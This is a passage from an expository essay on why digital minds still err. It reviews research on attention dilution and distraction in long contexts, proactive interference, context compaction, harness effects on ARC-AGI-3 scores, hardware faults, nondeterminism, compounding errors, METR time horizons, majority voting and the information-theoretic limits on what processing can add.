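Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the scores by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the number of documents, which helps the target's lead grow as fast as ln N. They also restricted some layers to the most promising documents. Together, the changes raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional embedding search with a model of the same size. The model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, so the unfamiliar length may have caused part of the original failure.

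Other designs replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of formulas that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that attention can stay concentrated in very long texts. Dilution therefore results from one common formula and is not inherent to digital minds.

### Irrelevant sentences and long documents

Early chatbots were easy to distract. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems, such as a mention of someone else's rent in a question about a bank balance. The models of the time got far fewer problems right. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped somewhat.

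The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models' accuracy depended on where a fact appeared in the text they were given. They gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. It scored 56% with no documents at all, so a document in the middle was no help on average. People who hear a list of words also remember the beginning and end best, although, unlike the models, they cannot look back at the list.

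Developers soon trained models that could find a single odd sentence in a very long text almost every time. The models succeeded partly because the question and the sentence often shared words. In early 2025 a test called NoLiMa removed that clue. A question might ask which character had been to Dresden, when the text said only that one character lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99% to 70%.

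In July 2025 the company Chroma published *Context Rot*, which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept the tasks simple and varied mainly the amount of surrounding text. The models became less reliable as the text grew. A single distractor that resembled the right answer lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The models usually found a hidden sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences than when it left them in order.

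In another of Chroma's experiments, models answered questions about earlier conversations clearly better when given only the roughly 300 relevant tokens than when given the full record of about 113,000. A model given the full record has to find the relevant passages as well as reason about them, so the difference measures both problems together. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a search database that selects text for models, but other tests support it.

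### When old information competes with new

Irrelevant text is most disruptive when it resembles the answer. When similar items disrupt recall, psychologists call it interference, or proactive interference if older items disrupt the recall of newer ones.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychological test of proactive interference for language models. The model received a long stream of updates to 46 keys, which were categories such as tools or landforms. Each update gave a key a new value, so "tools" might change from plunger to ruler to hammer. Every key received between 3 and 400 updates, and updates to different keys were mixed in random order. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of each key.

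The task needs no reasoning beyond finding the last mention of each word. Yet accuracy fell as the number of updates grew in every model tested, from one with 0.6 billion weights to some with several hundred billion. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The largest models declined most slowly, while nearly all the mid-sized ones went from perfect scores to zero by 400 updates.

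Most of the wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. With more updates, the errors shifted towards the first few values, and some models gave words that had never appeared. Model size predicted how well a model resisted interference, but context window length did not.

More updates also make the text longer, so length might have caused the errors instead. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when reporting two keys but less than 5% right when reporting all 46, so length alone does not explain the errors. But reporting 46 values is also more work than reporting two, and the experiment does not separate the effect of interference from the effect of the extra work.

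Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, made a cleaner comparison by testing models on texts of the same length with and without outdated values. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the other lines were unrelated to the key it was asked about, but did worse as the text included more old values for that key. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right key. Several larger models, including GPT-4o, also made mistakes after 64 updates but made none on texts of the same length without the updates.

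The softmax formula suggests that old values do so much harm because enough of them can together outweigh the current value, even if each gets less weight than it does. If the current value scores 2 points more than each old one, it gets 88% of their combined weight when there is one old value, 51% when there are seven and 10% when there are 64.

Guo and colleagues also found signs that the models still held the current value. They trained a simple classifier to read it from the numbers in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85%. The information is present but does not reach the answer, much as when a person has a name on the tip of their tongue.

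### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately set information aside when told that it no longer matters. Wang and Sun tested whether models could do the same by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the models' errors were often values from just before the instruction. Instructions to concentrate on what came next did little better.

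Guo and colleagues saw something similar in conversations about a user's preferences that included a sentence saying an earlier preference was no longer current. Moving this sentence closer to the final question, without rewording it, raised the share of outdated answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. A reminder that something is out of date can apparently affect a weak model in the same way as another mention of it.

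Wang and Sun found that inserting a fake exchange worked better than giving an instruction. In the exchange, the user asked for the current values, the model appeared to answer, and the user started a new task with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But the break works by reducing the influence of everything before it, which would be harmful in a task that needed the earlier information.

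### Did people take the same test?

Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models with human recall, which they say levels off as outdated items accumulate. They did not give their own test to people. Their project's web page puts human accuracy at about 100% but gives no data.

As evidence of the levelling off, they cite experiments that Klaus Oberauer and Katrin Vockenberg published in 2009. People remembered a few letters or patterns in different places on a screen and replaced them with new ones up to 20 times. Their recall of the final items generally did not get worse with more replacements. This is good evidence that people can discard outdated items from working memory, but they had to remember only a few items at a time, while the models were given 46 keys, each updated up to 400 times.

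A person who heard Wang and Sun's stream read aloud would have to track 46 values with a working memory that holds about four, and would probably do very badly. A person with the printed list could search from the bottom for the last mention of each key and, given enough time, get nearly everything right. The model is more like the person with the list, because the whole text is available to it. Its poor results are therefore a weakness, but they do not show that its working memory is smaller than a person's.

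*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in all of them, old items disrupted recall of new ones more than new items disrupted recall of old ones. Experiments in which people learn pairs of words typically find the reverse. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

### Reasoning before answering

In the spring of 2025, writing out their working did not seem to help models, although it could let them search the text step by step instead of relying on a single act of attention. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with versions that answered directly, and only one of the four did better. Several ran out of space to write their working at about 100 updates or fewer. Models could also write correctly that the answer was at the end of the text and still give the wrong answer.

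Newer models do much better on simple updates. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 prompts, each containing 256 outdated values. GPT-4o gave outdated answers on 32 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. At least for prompts of this size, these results are evidence against Wang and Sun's expectation that interference is an inherent property of the transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use.

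The best models that Guo and colleagues tested still get most questions wrong in harder versions. The researchers wrote warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 places, and asked what was in a given place at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, but it ran out of room on nine others. When the researchers supplied the final state directly, both models answered all 40 correctly.

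This is less clearly a failure of attention. An item's position depends on a chain of earlier moves, so one mistake can spoil the answer even if the model attends to the right line every time. Few people could replay 2,048 moves in their heads, but a short program could do it without error, and an agent that can run code could write one.

### Clearing and summarising the context

The most direct remedy is to remove the distracting text. If an agent has opened 50 web pages and only three still matter, the software can delete the other 47 from its context window. Anthropic, which sells a product that does this, reported in September 2025 that automatically clearing old tool results improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal test of long tasks. The company reported a 39% gain when it also added an external store for notes.

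Deleting text is risky when the software cannot predict what will matter later. Many systems therefore replace old text with a summary, a process called compaction. This removes most of the distractors, but any mistake or omission in the summary can affect everything that follows.

Another approach leaves the text in place and adjusts the attention scores. Guo and colleagues raised the scores of current values and lowered those of outdated ones. This increased the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89% without changing its weights, while a written reminder of the current value increased it only to 65%. With some other models, the reminder worked better. Both methods relied on a separate program to identify the right value first, so the experiment shows that attention affects the answer but does not provide a general solution.

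Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, tried to make a model do this for itself. The method, SleepGate, is inspired by the theory that sleep weakens outdated memories in the brain. The model periodically pauses to look for entries that later ones have replaced. A small network gives each entry a score r between 0 and 1 for how much it still matters, and the model adds 5 × ln r to that entry's attention score. An entry with r = 0.01 loses 23 points, which divides its weight by about ten billion. The entry remains, so a later pass can restore it if the network was wrong.

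After a key had been updated 10 times, SleepGate found the latest value 97% of the time, while five other methods each did so less than 18% of the time. But Xie's model had only 793,000 weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as the small version of Llama 3. Xie also trained it for this kind of task. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a large model doing ordinary work.

### One model, two scores

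ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The organisation ARC Prize created it to compare AI systems with people, who can solve all the games. A model needs software called a harness to pass it each new screen and carry out its moves. The harness also determines which parts of its earlier work the model can still see.

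OpenAI investigated after its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and short notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

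In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

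Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. The weights were the same throughout, so the same model can perform very differently depending on how the surrounding software manages its context. At the highest setting, the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

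The gap does not measure distraction, because the Provider Adapter changes two things at once and ARC Prize did not test them separately. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning, which mainly prevents a loss of memory. It also uses compaction, which can reduce distraction as well, but OpenAI said only that a fuller context window "can slightly impair performance". Small differences between the scores also mean little, since Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%).

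Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but that gap doesn't show how much Astra improved on earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

The fairer harness for comparing models with people depends on what one wants to compare. ARC Prize's human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the Provider Adapter gives Astra something similar. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too, and plans to publish both scores.

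## Careless mistakes in long tasks

People sometimes know what to do but do something else. The psychologist Donald Norman called such actions slips in 1981 and sorted a large collection of them by cause. In one, a person counting pages at a copying machine went from "eight, nine, ten" to "jack, queen, king" because he had recently been playing cards. James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) also discusses lapses, in which a person forgets a step, such as taking the original out of the copier. A doctor who follows a mistaken textbook has made neither a slip nor a lapse, because she did what she meant to do.

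The more often people make such errors, the stronger the case for a machine advantage.

### How often people slip

In 2003 Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues reported on 50 American pharmacies, where observers checked 4,481 prescriptions and found 77 errors, a rate of 1.7%. They judged five of these to be clinically important. In 2018 Vivek Dhakal and colleagues analysed the typing of 168,000 volunteers, who left about 1.2% of characters wrong even after making corrections.

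Safety engineers often need an error rate for a task that nobody has measured, so they use tables of typical values. HEART, a method J. C. Williams published in 1986, gives an error rate of 9% for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. For a routine, highly practised task that needs little skill, it gives 2%. For a completely familiar task done by a well-trained, motivated person with time to correct errors, it gives 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. These are rough values, and the range for the last one runs from 1 in 12,500 to nearly 1 in 100.

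Language models make some errors that look like Norman's card-player slip. In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a likely English sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is the same for both, so the model was partly writing what usually comes next instead of following the procedure.

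### Faults in the hardware

Errors of functioning, Turing's term for mistakes caused by physical faults, happen in modern computers. A processor contains several cores, which carry out instructions. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few cores in every several thousand machines that sometimes gave wrong results without warning. The same year, engineers at Facebook described a core that calculated 1.1⁵³, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156. The software used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them.

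In 2023, researchers working with Alibaba reported tests of more than a million processors. About 3.6 in every 10,000 had faults of this kind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call microprocessors "no longer entirely reliable". Training a large model uses so many chips for so long that some faults are almost certain. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption.

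A faulty processor core usually goes wrong only on particular instructions, so it is very unlikely to spoil any given answer. Faults in the software that runs a model can affect many more people. In August 2025 a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The model's weights were unchanged, but the system running them was not working as designed. Users could easily have mistaken the errors for carelessness by the model.

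### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A person who does the same sum twice may get it right one time and wrong the other. A language model's answers also vary, mainly because the software picks tokens partly at random. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answers may still differ.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

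The variation came from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the result slightly. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

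The company rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the group, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that full consistency takes about 34% more computing time.

This variation is not an error of functioning, because rounding is part of the design. Removing the variation doesn't make a model more accurate, since a consistent model repeats its mistakes, but it lets engineers replay a mistake exactly, change one thing and see whether it happens again. In principle they could do this with any digital mind, including an upload, but they can't return a pharmacist to the moment before she picked up the wrong bottle.

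### How small errors build up

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A low error rate can still make a long task nearly impossible:

| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
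| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round. The number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln s / ln p

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, but barely changes its score on a short test, where nearly every answer was already right. Sinha and colleagues therefore think short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

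The formula is too pessimistic for work in which errors do limited damage. With an error rate of 1.7% per prescription, a pharmacist has only an 18% chance of getting 100 in a row right, but one wrong prescription doesn't spoil the other 99. The formula also leaves out error correction. If someone notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

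### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

When a model fails at a long task, it may have lacked knowledge, chosen a bad plan or slipped while following a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only a slip could cause failure. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, they supplied one word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

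All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. They were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each was the whole task, but they made errors when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

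Accuracy also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own. When all of these were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100, although smaller models had declined. When some were wrong, the large models became less accurate too, and adding more errors lowered their accuracy further.

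A likely explanation is that training teaches a model to predict how a text will continue, and a record full of wrong totals will probably contain more. People tend to react differently. Patrick Rabbitt found in 1966 that people responding to signals as fast as they could slowed down just after an error, although later studies have had mixed results on whether slowing down makes them more accurate.

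Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their training may have optimized them for correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also deleted their old working after each turn, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models without reasoning. Telling a model to check its earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks filled the context window and contained mistakes.

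The task is artificial, and real agents can usually see the results of their actions. Sinha and colleagues therefore read other researchers' records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on a general assistance test resembled this effect, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks in a text-based world. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task was wrong.

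They also tested how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models handled no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step carried the same risk of error, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, a lower rate than HEART's typical value for a careful expert doing familiar work.

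A short, ordinary program could keep the total through millions of steps without an error. A language model on the same hardware makes careless mistakes, so avoiding them is a property of certain programs, not an inherent advantage of digital minds.

### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering and related fields and records or estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to summarise the results. They fit a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

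Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon comes from setting S(t) to 0.8:

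t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from errors.

If the failure rate is constant during a task, a model's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours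 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap. In February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80% success rate, a ratio of 0.07. METR later reduced the 50% estimate to about 12 hours.

People also depart from the half-life model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the expected rate as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.)

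### Why the 80% horizon is so short

One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An agent might misunderstand the instructions at the start, for example, but be fairly safe once it has a working method. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), adopted this view after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

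Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. A horizon of 27 minutes requires a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. Ord wrote that this puzzled him and suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

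Ord noted in 2025 that a falling curve can also appear when the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.22, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 0.322. The agent fails the unsuitable tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on after several hours are mostly suitable ones.

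*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that METR's curves cannot be used to tell these explanations apart. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Comparing repeated attempts at a short task with single attempts at a longer one can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This is true even if some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the rate falls as a task goes on, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so succeeding once at the two-hour task is more likely than succeeding twice at the one-hour task. If the rate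 rises, it is less likely.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older data, the test suggested that the rate for all five leading models does not simply fall, and may rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had completed while being timed were included, the test was inconclusive for all ten leading models.

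The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao checked it. A rising rate could mean that mistakes pile up, or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

Zhao also reports that Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that when an agent attempted one of METR's tasks several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Random slips would often cause an agent to fail one attempt and succeed on another. An agent that fails every time more likely lacks an ability the task requires, so METR's horizons probably measure competence at least as much as care.

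The 80% figure may also be unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. If the success rate hardly changes over this range, a small change in an agent's results could move its 80% horizon by many minutes. The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

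Much useful work needs more than 80% reliability, and estimates of time horizons are even more uncertain at those levels. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised its horizon estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The models had not changed, so these shifts give a rough idea of how much a horizon estimate depends on the choice of tasks. In May, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

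In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, models had to design new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and more careful execution would not have fixed a design that was poor from the start.

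Written reasoning contributes a lot to long horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning and estimated a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, which also differed from METR's.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, in its own work, people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Its *Research acceleration* update (November 2026) estimates that, from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

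These figures also test the half-life model, because tasks in the longer group take about twice as long. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so October's 46% would fall to 21% and March's 23% to 5%. OpenAI reported 35% and 13%. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies, which could again mean either that the rate declines or that the tasks vary in difficulty. The tasks clearly do vary, since agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

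The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR-style horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. On his reading of company data, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The METR-style estimates he compares these with are more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes skilled outsiders, while an expert who knows a company's code may finish the same job up to ten times faster.

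### Reducing errors by voting

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theory of how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His basic method was to do the same calculation several times and take the majority result. If three copies each err with probability e, independently of one another, at least two are wrong with probability:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three copies each err 1% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 0.0298% of the time, or about 1 in 3,400. But if the part that counts the votes also errs 1% of the time, the final error rate is about 1.03%, slightly worse than using one copy and no vote. Von Neumann's solution was to use several vote counters too. He calculated that repeated three-way voting can keep errors under control only if each counter errs less than one time in six.

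Voting after every step works better than voting only at the end. A task of 100 steps, each done with 99% accuracy, succeeds 37% of the time. If three copies each do the whole task and vote only on the final result, at least two are right about 30% of the time, so voting lowers the success rate unless the wrong results differ and the correct one can win with a single vote. If the copies vote after every step, accuracy per step rises to 99.97% and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time.

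In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this approach on a very long task. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, and with 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They supplied the strategy and had a small OpenAI model choose each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. With independent errors, a model that is right 99% of the time would pick the wrong move this way only about once in a million votes:

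chance of a wrong decision = 1 / (1 + (0.99/0.01)³) ≈ 1/970,000

The system completed the puzzle without an error, but Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved their running totals only slightly. A likely reason is that their votes were all based on the same history, including its mistakes, while Meyerson's were based only on the current position of the discs. Votes on the puzzle are also easy to count because there is one correct move at each point. Counting is much harder when the answers are, for example, three differently worded legal opinions.

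Another way to check work is to give it to a reviewer who looks for faults, as Sumner did in the Bun port. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer helps, because a plausible argument for a wrong step can mislead the reviewer as well as the writer. If each check starts a new conversation, a digital reviewer also avoids the decline that Mackworth found in human watchers.

### Errors that copies share

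Von Neumann's formula fails if the copies make the same errors. Suppose that each copy errs 1% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared weakness. The majority will be wrong whenever that weakness causes an error, so voting reduces the error rate only from 1% to about 0.51%. If all errors are shared, voting doesn't reduce the rate at all. Exact copying is an inherent advantage of digital minds, but exact copies also have the same gaps in knowledge. Three copies of a language model would give the same answer with the randomness off and the rounding fixed.

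Separate runs of the same agent often fail on the same tasks. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs failed independently, following Ord's half-life model, an agent's horizon for succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of its horizon for a single success. A 2026 analysis of METR's records by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, found that the four-success horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Four attempts therefore all succeed or all fail more often than they would if they were independent.

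Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random from the four options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year with another measure of similarity. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, which makes it risky to rely on one model to check another.

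People working separately make the same mistakes too. In a study published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students and graduates independently write the same program, then ran a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

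## The limits set by the quality of information

A digital mind with fast hardware and an exact memory that it can search reliably can still be wrong, because its conclusions depend on what it has read or observed. Similarly, a driver who has perfectly memorised a 20-year-old road map and follows it without error may head for a bridge that no longer exists, and studying the map for longer would not help.

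### What processing cannot add

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives this idea an exact form. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits of uncertainty about X that disappear when someone learns Y. Let X be a fact about the world, Y a record of it, and Z anything that a mind produces from the record alone, such as a summary or a conclusion. The data-processing inequality is:

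I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a record cannot add information about the world that the record lacks. For example, a security camera's picture may be too blurred to tell a 3 from an 8 on a number plate. Software can produce a sharp 8, but that 8 is only a guess based on what number plates usually look like. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, points out that processing can still reduce noise and make calculations manageable, but cannot replace missing data.

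### Ten witnesses or one

Suppose a car went through a traffic light that was equally likely to be red or green, so the odds that it was red are 1 to 1. A witness who is right 70% of the time says it was red. She would say so 70% of the time if the light was red and 30% of the time if it was green, so her report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If ten such witnesses judge independently and all say red, the odds become:

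(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

Now suppose there was only one witness, and nine newspapers copied her account from a tenth. The copies would match the original whatever the colour of the light, so they leave the odds unchanged. Ten reports that the light was red give odds of only 7 to 3. A mind that treated them as independent would be 99.98% sure the light was red, but would be wrong 30% of the time.

A machine that remembered every newspaper perfectly could still mistake ten copies of one observer's report for ten independent reports. Language models are especially prone to this mistake because repetition strengthens what they memorise, whether it comes from ten observers or one. Developers remove duplicates before training, but they can easily miss a copied story that someone has reworded.

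### What more thinking can add

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to extract information from a record. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to identify them, because no other pair of primes has that product. But if the product has 600 digits, no publicly known method could find the pair on today's computers within a lifetime. Anyone who found it would have learned something useful, even though they would have gained no information according to the inequality.

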